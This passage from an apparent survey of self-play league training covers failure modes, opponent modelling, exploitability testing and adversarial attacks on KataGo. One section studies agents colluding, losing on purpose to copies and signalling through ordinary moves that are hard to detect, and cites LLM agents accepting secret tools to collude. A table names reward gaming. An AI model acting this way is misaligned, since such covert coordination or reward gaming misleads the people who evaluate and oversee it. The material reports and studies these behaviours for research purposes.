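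An early program can cost far more to train than its game requires. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) compares two programs for the board game Stratego, neither of them trained in a league. At 2025 prices, training DeepMind's DeepNash would cost roughly $3 million to $4.5 million, while training the newer Ataraxos costs less than $8,000. *JEV-Star* (2026) avoids training for StarCraft II by using existing language models, one for frequent actions and another for occasional plans, which replaces the training cost with a cost for every game.

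For a developer with a small budget, the StarCraft II results suggest improving the imitation agent before adding exploiters. In the small experiments, human data raised AlphaStar's rating far more than exploiters did, and exploiters that restart from a weak imitation agent may never catch up with the main agent. Mixing self-play with PFSP also takes few extra resources, because it only changes how the league chooses opponents.

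### How leagues fail

The experiments point to seven common failures:

| Failure | Signs | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Forgetting or cycling** | The lowest win rate against past versions falls, or old players return to the Nash equilibrium | More games against past players, especially forgotten ones |
| **Narrow play** | Agents use few units or repeat one attack, and separate runs end with the same strategy | Human strategies to follow, or different starting points for exploiters |
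| **Weak exploiters** | They keep reaching the time limit without winning 70% of games | More time, or a start from an earlier exploiter or the main agent |
| **Repetitive exploiters** | Several strong exploiters with the same strategy join in a short time, and the main agent's estimates of its chances change sharply | More time between copies, or a start from exploiters that are slightly weaker than the main agent |
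| **Weak imitation agent** | Exploiters fall further behind after each reset, and the main agent improves slowly | Better human data, or a penalty based on a recent version of the agent |
| **Gaming the strategy reward** | The agent collects the reward for following z but leaves out a key building | Reward only the items before the first mistake |
| **Undiscovered weaknesses** | Ratings in the league rise, but a new exploiter or a person wins easily | New exploiters with other starting points, strategies or training methods |

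Agents can learn to play narrowly in simple games too. *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) reports that self-play agents for Street Fighter kept repeating a crouching or jumping kick and didn't learn more advanced techniques. An agent trained only against the game's built-in opponents could learn a fixed sequence of buttons and almost ignore what its opponent did, because the game responds identically to identical inputs. To counter both problems, the researchers trained agents against a mix of both kinds of opponent.

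Failing exploiters are the hardest sign to interpret, because the main agent could be robust or the exploiters could be too weak. To find out which, a developer can freeze the main agent and train one exploiter against it for several times the usual limit, then another from a different starting point. If either soon wins most of its games, the league's exploiters were too weak. If both fail, the main agent is probably more robust, although a person or a different learning method might still beat it.

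## What copies learn about one another

In a game with cycles, a league's main agent would win more often if it could tell which opponent it was facing and switch to a strategy that beats it. Self-play gives an agent many chances to learn the habits of its copies and earlier versions. Copies could also use what they learn to help each other, but in a two-player zero-sum game they would have no reason to unless something outside the game depended on the result.

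### The value of knowing the opponent

Suppose opponents come from a known mixture in which agent j appears with probability q(j). A player who learns the opponent's identity before each game can choose the best counter every time. A player who doesn't has to choose one agent for all the games. The value of knowing is the difference between their average scores:

V = Σ q(j) max_i A(i, j) − max_i Σ q(j) A(i, j).

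Decision theorists call this kind of quantity the expected value of perfect information. It is never negative, because a player can always ignore the information.

Suppose the opponent is one of the three Go programs, each drawn a third of the time. A player who knows which one was drawn can choose the best counter to it. Zen scores 0.1 against the value version, the value version scores 0.2 against the policy version, and the policy version scores 0.5 against Zen, for an average of 0.267. Without that knowledge, the best single choice is the policy version, which averages 0.1. Knowing the opponent is therefore worth 0.167, which raises the win rate from 60% to about 77%.

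The table gives the same calculation for other examples. The figures are new calculations from the payoffs given earlier, not published results.

| Agents, each drawn equally often | Average with the best counter to each | Best average for one agent | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice, club player and expert** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Elo's model, log-odds ratings 0, 2 and 4** | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
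| **Win rates 60%, 60% and 90%** | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| **Three Go programs** | 0.267 | 0.100 | 0.167 |
| **Rock, paper and scissors** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In an additive game, the top-rated agent is the best counter to every opponent, so knowing who the opponent is doesn't help. The same is true of monotonic games that follow Elo's model, and of any game with a consistent order and no ties if the scoring records only who wins. When the scoring uses win rates, a consistent order isn't always enough. If the first player beats each of the others 60% of the time and the second beats the third 90% of the time, the best counter to the third is the second, so a player who knows the opponent can gain a little.

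The value also depends on the mixture. It rises to 0.21 if the three Go programs appear with their equilibrium weights, because no single agent scores above zero against that mixture. Luck can also raise the value. For ten equally good agents with 100 games per pair, the formula gives about 0.05 on average, because it takes the highest of several noisy results for each opponent. An analyst can avoid this by choosing the counters from one half of the games and scoring them on the other half.

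Knowing which mixture an opponent uses is different from knowing what it will do in a particular game. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent gains nothing by learning that its opponent plays the even mixture, but if it learns the opponent's next choice, it can win the game and score 1. An agent that plays the even mixture therefore can't be beaten on average, even by an opponent with an exact copy of its weights, as long as its random draws stay secret.

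Finally, the calculation covers only the agents in the table. An agent that identifies its opponent in the first few moves and then adapts counts as a single agent. Adding such an agent to the table could reduce the value of being told the opponent's identity to almost nothing.

### Strategies that announce their identity

An agent can identify its opponent without being told if the opponent's moves reveal its identity. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Since n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ messages, each of 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down to a whole number) can have its own code. The researchers prove that for any antisymmetric table of wins, draws and losses between that many strategies, the game contains strategies that produce exactly those results.

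The proof constructs the strategies in four steps:

1. Choose the table of results, P, and give each strategy a binary number as its identity.
2. Each strategy uses its opening moves to spell out its own number and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
3. Each strategy contains a copy of the whole table, in which it looks up the result P(i, j).
4. Both strategies play towards that result. If several sequences of moves lead to it, they both follow the one that comes first in an order fixed in advance.

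For example, two bits give four strategies, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The table could make each beat the next, with 11 beating 00. When 00 meets 01, both see from the table that 00 should win, so 01 lets it win. With n bits, the same method gives a cycle of length 2ⁿ.

Rock-paper-scissors is a 0-bit game because the first move settles the result. For Tic-Tac-Toe, the researchers worked backwards through every position to find the set of moves that lets players send the most bits. Choosing among k moves sends log₂ k bits, to which they added whatever both players can still be sure of sending afterwards. The highest total is 5.58 bits, so any table of results among 47 strategies can occur.

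In Go, each player can send its message by placing stones on its own half of the board. There are 180 places for the first stone, 179 for the second and so on, which makes 180! possible sequences, or about 1,094 bits. Either player can still resign afterwards, so both results remain possible. Go must therefore contain a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, with the number of bits rounded down to 1,000. At 60 actions per second, a ten-minute game of StarCraft allows at least 36,000 bits, even if each action carries only one bit.

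The theorem shows that these strategies can exist in a game, but not that training will find them. After 01 reads the code of 00, it has to lose a game it could still win, and training that rewards wins would teach it to try to win. Czarnecki and colleagues describe these strategies as very weak. They also warn against trying to cover a game's cycles by asking agents to lose to certain opponents, because agents can lose in too many ways that teach the others nothing.

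Training in a zero-sum game rewards agents for reading their opponents, but not for announcing their own identity. *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a training method for zero-sum games with hidden information, points out that a communication channel has no equilibrium value in such a game. If a message helps the receiver, it hurts the sender by the same amount, so the sender does better to stay silent or mislead.

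### Three places to store the information

Information about opponents can be in an agent's weights, in its memory or in a separate input:

| Place | Where the information comes from | Can it change during a game? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Earlier training games | No | An exploiter's fixed counter to the current main agent |
| **Memory** | Events earlier in the same game | Yes | AlphaStar's recurrent network, which retains past observations |
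| **Explicit input** | The developer or a separate prediction program | Only if the source updates it | A list of how likely each opponent is |

A counter-strategy stored in an agent's weights works without the agent identifying its opponent, but it may fail when the opponent changes. It can also be hard to separate from the agent's understanding of the game. *NashDreamer* argues that an agent trained against a population of its past versions learns the rules and those versions' habits together. For example, if each player hides a fleet, the agent may use the position of its own ships to predict where the opponent's are. This could work against a copy but fail badly against an unfamiliar opponent.

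*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained language models against frozen copies of themselves in a 50-round game between a seeker and a hider. In one series of runs, the same model played both roles after training, and the seeker's average winning score rose from 6.8 points to 17. The model may have become better at predicting its own hiding, more predictable when hiding, or both. A differently trained model in the paper scored about 27 points against an opponent that repeats a choice after a win and changes it after a loss, but it lost to GPT-5.4 by 10 to 12 points. Training against a copy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will predict a stronger opponent well.

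Using memory or an explicit input to adapt to an opponent is usually called opponent modelling. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) defines it as a function that turns the available data, such as the moves so far, into an estimate of the opponent's strategy. The agent then uses this estimate to choose a response. In self-play, the opponents keep learning too, so data from earlier games may describe strategies they no longer use.

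### A population in one network

*NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) stores a whole population in a single network. The network receives its view of the game and a list of probabilities, one for each member of the population, and trains to score as highly as possible against opponents drawn with those probabilities. Each member is the same network given a different list. For example, if the list puts all its probability on a member that plays rock, the network plays its counter to rock.

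The list gives the mixture from which opponents are drawn but not the current opponent, so the network still has to infer that from play. During training, the part that estimates future scores does receive the opponent's identity. The researchers also used these estimates to fill in the payoff matrix without playing separate games for every pair.

In a purely transitive game, NeuPL behaves like self-play, because every member has the same best response. This is roughly what happened in simulated two-a-side football, where each member trained mostly against the one before it.

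The results were quite different in running-with-scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players walk around a map and collect rocks, papers and scissors. Each sees only a small area in front of it, and the winner depends on what the two have collected when they meet. Players can find clues about what their opponent is collecting. If rocks have disappeared, for example, the opponent may be collecting them.

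The first three members of the population each collected mainly one kind of item. The fourth watched its opponent and then collected the counter, which let it beat any mixture of the first three. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, nobody can beat an even mixture of the three moves, because players can't observe anything before choosing. The fifth trained specifically against the fourth and learned to deceive it. Reading opponents can become a weakness if an opponent learns to give false clues.

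Liu and colleagues also found that experience with weak opponents helped an agent learn to beat strong ones. Agents that began with random weights learned to beat an equilibrium mixture of the population's first two members, but not mixtures of the first four or seven. Agents that began with the vision and memory parts of the trained network learned to beat all three. These parts came from the same run that produced the opponents, so they may have contained information about those opponents as well as general skill.

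*Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2024) presents a later version of the method, which trains each new response against fixed opponents while the shared network learns to imitate that response.

### Identifying an opponent during a game

An extension called simplex-NeuPL trains the network against random mixtures of the population as well as those chosen by the Nash rule. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) compares an informed policy, which receives the true mixture of opponents, with an uninformed policy, which is told that all opponents are equally likely. Both use the same network, so the comparison isolates the effect of the input.

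They first tested the two policies on a five-card version of the bidding game goofspiel, in which players could see who won each prize but not what the opponent had bid. The game was small enough to calculate the exact best response to any mixture. The informed policy scored almost as much as this best response. The uninformed policy scored clearly less, though the gap narrowed as the true mixtures became more even, which left less information in the input.

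The researchers tested whether the network identified its opponents by training a small extra network to name the opponent from the main network's memory. Training the extra network couldn't change the main one, so any information it found was there because the main network had learned to win. They compared the extra network's answers with the exact probabilities from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each opponent's initial probability by how likely that opponent was to produce the events so far.

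For example, suppose the opponent is equally likely to be A, which wins the first prize in 80% of games, or B, which wins it in 20%. If the opponent wins the first prize, the chance that it is A rises from 50% to 80%. If the percentages are the same for the second prize and the opponent wins that too, the chance rises to 94%.

The extra network's probabilities stayed close to the exact ones. The uninformed policy began the game with less information about its opponent but soon caught up. An agent can therefore learn to identify opponents by training to win against a mixture of them, without a separate reward for identifying them.

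In goofspiel, this information arrives too late to be fully useful, because every bid uses up a card. The uninformed policy scored about the same as the population's Nash mixture. In running-with-scissors, it scored far higher, because players can look around before they commit to a plan. The Nash mixture can't do this, because it picks one member of the population before the game and keeps it to the end.

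An agent often doesn't need to know exactly who its opponent is. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the second player's sensible strategies in Kuhn poker with two numbers, the probabilities of betting in two situations. The optimal strategy sets both to one third. The other strategies fall into six regions, each with a single winning counter-strategy for the first player. An agent therefore only needs to estimate which region its opponent is in, though this may take many hands near a boundary.

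Language models can make this kind of estimate explicitly. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), the agent reads the moves so far at each round and picks the opponent's likely strategy from a list. It then simulates several responses and plays the first move of the best one. The method is limited by the list, because the agent has to treat an opponent whose strategy isn't listed as if they were playing one that is.

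### Seeing through the fog in StarCraft II

StarCraft II hides most of the map, so an agent has to infer what its opponent is building. AlphaStar's value function estimates how likely the agent is to win. During training, Vinyals and colleagues gave this function the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. In an experiment with fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of games, compared with 22% for agents whose value function received only their own observations.

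Giving the value function hidden information makes it easier to separate good decisions from luck. Suppose an attack wins 90% of the time against a small hidden army and 10% against a large one, and both are equally common. A value function that isn't given the army's size predicts a 50% chance of winning, so a win over a small army counts as much better than expected. If it is given the size, it predicts 90%, and the same win is only slightly better than expected. The variance of the prediction error falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the agent needs fewer games to learn whether the attack was a good idea.

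AlphaStar doesn't use its value function in real games, so the 82% doesn't show that it could read its opponents. In its official games on Battle.net, it had no information about who the opponent was and could adapt only through its memory of the current game. The researchers note that games played this way don't measure how easily someone could exploit it over repeated games.

Huang and colleagues argue that AlphaStar rarely scouted well and reacted slowly to the opponent's strategy. For ROA-Star, they therefore trained a network on about 121,000 human games to summarise the opponent's visible units, buildings and technology, and to predict hidden information such as how many units of each type the opponent has. They then stopped training this network and gave its summary to the agents in the league as an extra input.

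Agents were also rewarded for scouting. Every 30 seconds, an agent received a reward if its predictions of the hidden information had become more accurate. A drop in accuracy brought no penalty, because later stages of a game are harder to predict.

To test the additions, the researchers trained two main agents for five days, one with the prediction and scouting reward and one without. They played both against four agents that each specialised in one strategy:

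| Opponent's strategy | Win rate without the additions | Win rate with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Void Rays (flying units)** | 54% | 60% |
| **Hidden Dark Shrine (invisible units)** | 50% | 56% |
| **Stalkers that teleport** | 22% | 52% |
| **Disruptors (explosive units)** | 48% | 58% |

The clearest gain was against Stalkers. If each win rate came from 100 games, as in the paper's other comparisons, the standard error of a difference would be about 7 percentage points, so the 6-point gains could be due to chance. The agents' behaviour is further evidence that the additions worked. The agent that had them chose different buildings for different opponents, including more cannons and other defences against invisible units, while the other agent kept closer to one plan.

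The additions alone also raised the lowest win rate against main agents from other leagues, from 6% to 19%. ROA-Star's exploiters alone raised it to 21%, and both together raised it to 50%. The two may work better in combination, perhaps because an agent can learn to recognise a strategy only if some opponent uses it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the scouting reward.

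### Can copies gain by helping each other?

If one copy deliberately loses a zero-sum game to another, it changes which copy wins but not their total. Sharing the reward doesn't change this. Suppose each copy's reward is its own score plus a fraction λ of the other's. A copy that scores u then receives

u − λu = (1 − λ)u.

If λ is below 1, the reward is smaller but the copy still does best by winning. If λ is 1, every result gives a reward of zero, so training has nothing to improve. A copy gains by losing only if λ is above 1, when its reward gives the other's score more weight than its own.

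*GameSmith* (2026), a method of self-play on automatically generated games, uses the same model to play both sides, so the model's reward averaged over the two sides is always zero. The method therefore trains the model on each side's own result and treats the opposing copy's moves as part of the environment, so neither side is rewarded for losing even though they share weights.

A prize for winning the whole tournament can give one copy a reason to lose to another on purpose. Suppose a rival has finished with 5.5 points. Copy A has 5 points, copy B has 3, and they have one game left, against each other, with one point for a win. A overtakes the rival half the time if both copies play normally with equal chances, and every time if B loses on purpose. Losing on purpose doesn't help B if its reward is its own points or the two copies' combined points, which are the same whoever wins. B gains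 only if it also benefits when A wins the prize, and that gain comes at the rival's expense.

A similar incentive could arise in training if a developer keeps only the highest-scoring agent and replaces the rest with copies of it. A group of similar agents could then do better by concentrating its wins in one member. Ordinary reinforcement learning is less likely to produce this behaviour, because it adjusts each agent according to that agent's own results.

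AlphaStar's exploiters help the main agents without being rewarded for it. They train to win, and the main agents then practise against them in the league. If an exploiter lost on purpose, it would score less and the main agents would learn little from it. A developer could instead reward an exploiter when the main agent's rating later rises. The exploiter's reward would then no longer be the opposite of the main agent's, and the exploiter might gain by holding back, for example by using a slightly weaker attack that the main agent could more easily learn to stop.

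### Deliberate losing and recognition signals

People do lose on purpose when a tournament rewards it. In badminton at the 2012 Olympics, each match was zero-sum but the tournament as a whole was not. Officials disqualified four pairs for trying to lose group matches to get a better draw in the next round.

Programmers have also combined deliberate losing with recognition signals. In a 2004 tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players can both gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by a fixed sequence of opening moves. Some then sacrificed their own scores to raise those of others, and the team took the top three places. The scheme closely resembles the codes in Czarnecki and colleagues' proof, but the programmers designed it, whereas a self-play agent would have to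 discover it.

None of the results above from StarCraft II, goofspiel or running-with-scissors shows a self-play agent losing to a copy on purpose or sending it a recognition signal. This is only weak evidence that agents never do so, because the experiments measured how well agents win, and a signal made of ordinary moves would be hard to notice. However, to use such a signal, exact copies would need a way to decide which of them should lose, such as who moves first. An exploiter could also learn to imitate the signal and win easily.

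Language models respond to being told whether they are playing copies of themselves, at least in games where players can gain by cooperating. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested four models in a repeated public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. They told each model that it was playing either another AI agent or itself. The choice of description significantly changed how much the models cooperated, but not always in the same direction.

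*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tells players, as a percentage, how similar another player's decision-making is to theirs, and reports that this can induce cooperation. The prompt also reminds them that everyone is trying to maximise their own points. Agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) have to infer this kind of information from play. An agent for the repeated prisoner's dilemma uses a model trained on past games to simulate the next 15 rounds before it chooses a move. If the simulation predicts that the other player will retaliate against cheating, cooperation can be the better choice. In a two-player zero-sum game, the same prediction can help one player only at the other's expense.

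With three or more players, two can cooperate against a third even if the total score is fixed. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studies competing language-model agents that can accept secret tools to collude with one another. It also examines the agents' explanations for signs that they recognised the unfairness or wanted a strategic advantage. Agents don't have to be copies to collude this way, but copies may find it easier to predict whether a partner will keep the agreement.

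## Testing whether an agent is strong beyond its own population

A payoff matrix covers only known agents, so it can miss cycles. Rock and paper, for example, appear to have a simple ranking until scissors is added. To learn how an agent will do against opponents from outside its population, a developer has to find or train such opponents, and the result depends on how thorough the search is.

### Why the payoff matrix can't close the gap

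A table of results between agents can't show that any of them is unbeatable in the whole game. For example, one game might have only rock and paper, while another also has scissors. The results between rock and paper are the same in both games, so any rating, cyclic share or equilibrium calculated from them is also the same, even though paper is unbeatable only in the first game. The argument works for tables of any size, because we can always add an agent that beats all the others without changing an existing entry. The rules of the game may make such an agent impossible, but the table alone can't show whether they do.

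Balduzzi and colleagues compare this gap to the exploration problem in reinforcement learning, where a learner can't tell how good an action is until it tries it. Statistics help only if future opponents come from the same source as the existing ones. If 300 agents drawn independently from one training process all lose to the agent under test, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the agents from that process would beat it. This bound doesn't apply to an opponent trained specifically to beat the agent.

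### Exploitability and its lower bound

In a symmetric zero-sum game, the exploitability of agent A is the highest average score that any strategy B can get against it:

e(A) = max_B f(B, A).

The exploitability of an agent A is the highest score any opponent can get against it. It is never negative, because a copy of A scores zero. Any single opponent's score is a lower bound, so if an exploiter scores 0.6, the exploitability is at least 0.6. If ten exploiters all lose, the lower bound is still zero. Their losses are evidence that A is strong only if the search for exploiters would probably have found a weakness had there been one.

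In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues tested a search method on agents whose exact exploitability they could calculate. They froze each agent, which turns the game into a single-player learning problem, and trained an opponent against it with tree search and reinforcement learning. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, the opponent won between 86% and almost 100% of the maximum possible against each agent.

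The researchers also tried three very simple strategies in a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em. They compared their method with local best response, an older search that relies on poker rules of thumb. The figures are winnings in big blinds (a standard forced bet), added over both seats:

| Frozen strategy | Exact maximum | Learned opponent | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always folds** | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
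| **Always calls** | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| **Plays at random** | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned opponent missed 31% of the possible winnings against a player that always calls, and the older method missed 35% against random play. It therefore makes sense to run several kinds of search and take the highest result, which is still a valid lower bound.

A strong opponent can fail to expose an agent's serious weaknesses. Equilibrium play, for example, can miss easy wins. In Leduc poker, a trained agent lost 0.72 per game to a strategy close to equilibrium, but a best response to the agent would have won about 2.39 per game. The agent was slightly more exploitable than random play.

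In chess and Go, exploitability alone is too crude a measure. A strong program that always plays the same way and loses to one clever sequence of moves has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs to beat the program.

### What each test can find

| Test | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
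| **Lowest win rate against all past versions** | Forgetting, and cycles within one training run | Any strategy that no past version used |
| **Held-out opponents built another way** | Skill that works only against the training population | Weaknesses that these opponents don't happen to reach |
| **Human opponents** | Weaknesses that people can find with general knowledge and adapt to within a few games | Unusual strategies, and anything that takes thousands of games to discover |
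| **New exploiter against the frozen agent** | Weaknesses specific to this agent, including very strange ones | Weaknesses beyond the exploiter's training method, starting point or budget |

AlphaStar's developers used the first three. Another option is to search for game settings, instead of opponents, that expose an agent's mistakes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, which finds a varied set of such settings without training anything. However, a weakness in an artificial setting matters less if no opponent can create that setting in a normal game.

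A recent Go match shows how far human opponents can test an agent. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Before the match, he said that people can't beat AI in an even game and that three stones would give him the advantage, as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

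Shin won the second game after starting a fight in the centre (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*) and the third by concentrating on territory. He won both with excellent conventional play, so the match gives a rough idea of KataGo's general strength under those conditions. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, and Shin said he wasn't confident that he could beat it consistently with two stones. The match didn't test for unusual weaknesses, which researchers had already found by training a program to look for them.

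### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against frozen versions of KataGo. They could run its network on any position but couldn't read its weights. The method has four parts:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against KataGo.
2. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
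3. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. It begins against an early version of KataGo that doesn't search. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions and then to versions that search more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. These wins were close to a technicality. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

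They repeated the attack against this protected version. The new adversary trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo and found a weakness in KataGo's actual play. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

A visit is one step of KataGo's search, so more visits mean a deeper or broader search. The adversary used 600 per move, and these were its results:

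| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing? | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Yes | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | No | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | No | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | No | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, its opponent's 97.3% win rate at that setting means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. More search helps, though the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware, so search on this scale isn't a practical defence.

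### A cycle that includes amateurs

The adversary loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the adversary. This cycle shows that the adversary has found a specific weakness and isn't simply a better Go player. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't help it. The attack that beat the latest KataGo did poorly against a much earlier version. Testing the latest KataGo against its predecessors might therefore have missed the problem, since an older version can be worse at Go but harder to beat with this attack.

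People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. In 2026, the world's top-ranked player asked for a two-stone handicap against a later version of KataGo. The two handicaps aren't directly comparable because the versions differ, but no single rating for KataGo could predict both results.

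The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. These win rates are low, but a player who loses to amateurs would hardly ever beat such programs with ordinary play. People have since used the same idea to beat several other strong programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

### Do the defences hold?

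In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, this training let KataGo win 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

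Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One was KataGo's continued training on positions from known attacks. Another was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the result. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. These are the results against new or further-trained adversaries:

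| Defence | Attack | Visits by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known positions, December 2023** | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| **Known positions, December 2023** | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| **Known positions, May 2024** | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds** | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| **Nine rounds** | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
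| **Transformer** | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then prevents KataGo from capturing back. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

A lower bound depends heavily on the attacker, as the figures for KataGo's own training show. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The May 2024 network was stronger and had trained on more attack positions, yet a new adversary won 56% at the same number of visits. The most likely explanation is that the new attack was better, so the 27% probably understated the earlier network's weakness.

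The nine rounds brought some benefits. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, and the separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. But training that adversary had taken less than 5% as much computation as training the program, and the last adversary in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The attacks differed mostly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People can deal with all these variations about equally easily, whereas the program seemed to learn to counter each one separately.

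Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks don't cause the weakness and suggest that self-play likely does, because a program that plays only itself may never explore the relevant positions. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat the purely convolutional network in 70% of 720 games. So the weakness can arise without self-play. Both kinds of training may include too few large rings.

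Their other network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers, lost only 24% of the games. This is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against it. KataGo's early defence also did well against the original adversary until a retrained one beat it, so we can't yet tell whether the mixed design is more robust. We also can't tell from the published win rates how exploitable KataGo is today, because its training site lists a strong new network from March 2026, later than any network in these attacks.

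A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the original attack, asked whether KataGo has one or two faults that further training could remove, or a huge number. The results so far fit something in between. Most of the reliable attacks use rings, so the programs may lack only a few concepts, but training on many examples hasn't taught them to handle rings in general.

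### Does strong play still contain cycles?

Wang and colleagues present their attack as a challenge to Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts few cycles among the strongest strategies. KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary games, yet it is in a cycle with amateurs, in which KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacking agent, and the attacking agent beats KataGo.

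One reply is that KataGo isn't near the top. In the spinning-top model, the strategies at the top are close to perfect play, and a program that loses 97.3% of its games to such a weak player is far from perfect, however well it does against everyone else. Nash clustering leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an amateur always beats the adversary and always loses to KataGo. The equilibrium of these three players is then 34% KataGo, 34% adversary and 32% amateur, so they all belong to the same cluster. A professional who beats both the amateur and the adversary would replace the amateur in the equilibrium, but wouldn't move KataGo into a higher cluster. KataGo also loses less often when more search improves its play, which fits this reply.

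But this defence makes the hypothesis much less useful. A perfect player can't be part of a cycle anyway, so the hypothesis matters in practice only if cycles become rare at levels that real agents reach. If KataGo isn't near the top, a developer can't tell from an agent's rating whether that agent is near the top. The narrowing with more search is also slow, since increasing KataGo's visits about 2,400 times, from 4,096 to 10 million, reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%.

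Alternatively, the hypothesis may fail for the agents that training produces. Self-play explores a small part of the game, and an agent can become extremely good in that part while remaining easy to beat elsewhere. Czarnecki and colleagues' board-game tables contained search programs, none of which had trained to beat a particular strong opponent, so the tables were unlikely to include a cycle like KataGo's. The failed defences make it harder to dismiss this cycle as an accident of one network.

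The hypothesis may still be true of Go as a whole, because it predicts that cycles are rare among the strongest agents, not absent. One family of attacks in one game doesn't show that cycles are as common among strong agents as among middling ones, and we don't have a representative sample of strong Go strategies in which to count them. But the attacks do undermine a practical conclusion people might draw from the hypothesis, that a highly rated agent needs few training opponents and is unlikely to have a serious weakness.

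### A short test plan

1. Freeze the agent and fix its search budget. Decide in advance how much computation the exploiters may use and whether they can query the agent's network.
2. Play the agent against all its past versions and against held-out opponents built by another method. Record the lowest win rate as well as the average.
3. Train several exploiters with different starting points and, if possible, different methods. Raise the agent's search budget as they improve.
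4. Train the same kinds of exploiter against an agent with a known weakness, such as a 2022 version of KataGo. This shows whether the search can find a weakness that is really there.
5. Play any successful exploiter against weaker players that the agent beats.
6. After fixing a weakness, train new exploiters against the fixed agent. The old exploiter can only show whether the old attack still works.

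| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The agent loses to a past version | Forgetting or a cycle within its own training |
| It beats past versions but loses to held-out opponents | Too narrow a training population |
| An exploiter beats the agent and other strong players | The exploiter may simply be a better player |
| An exploiter beats the agent but loses to weaker players | A specific weakness, and a cycle |
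| An exploiter wins only when the agent searches little | A weakness that search can cover, at least against this attack |
| Exploiters find the known weakness but can't beat the agent | No weakness within reach of these methods and this budget |
| Exploiters also miss the known weakness | The test is too weak to support a conclusion |

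## Self-play training of language models

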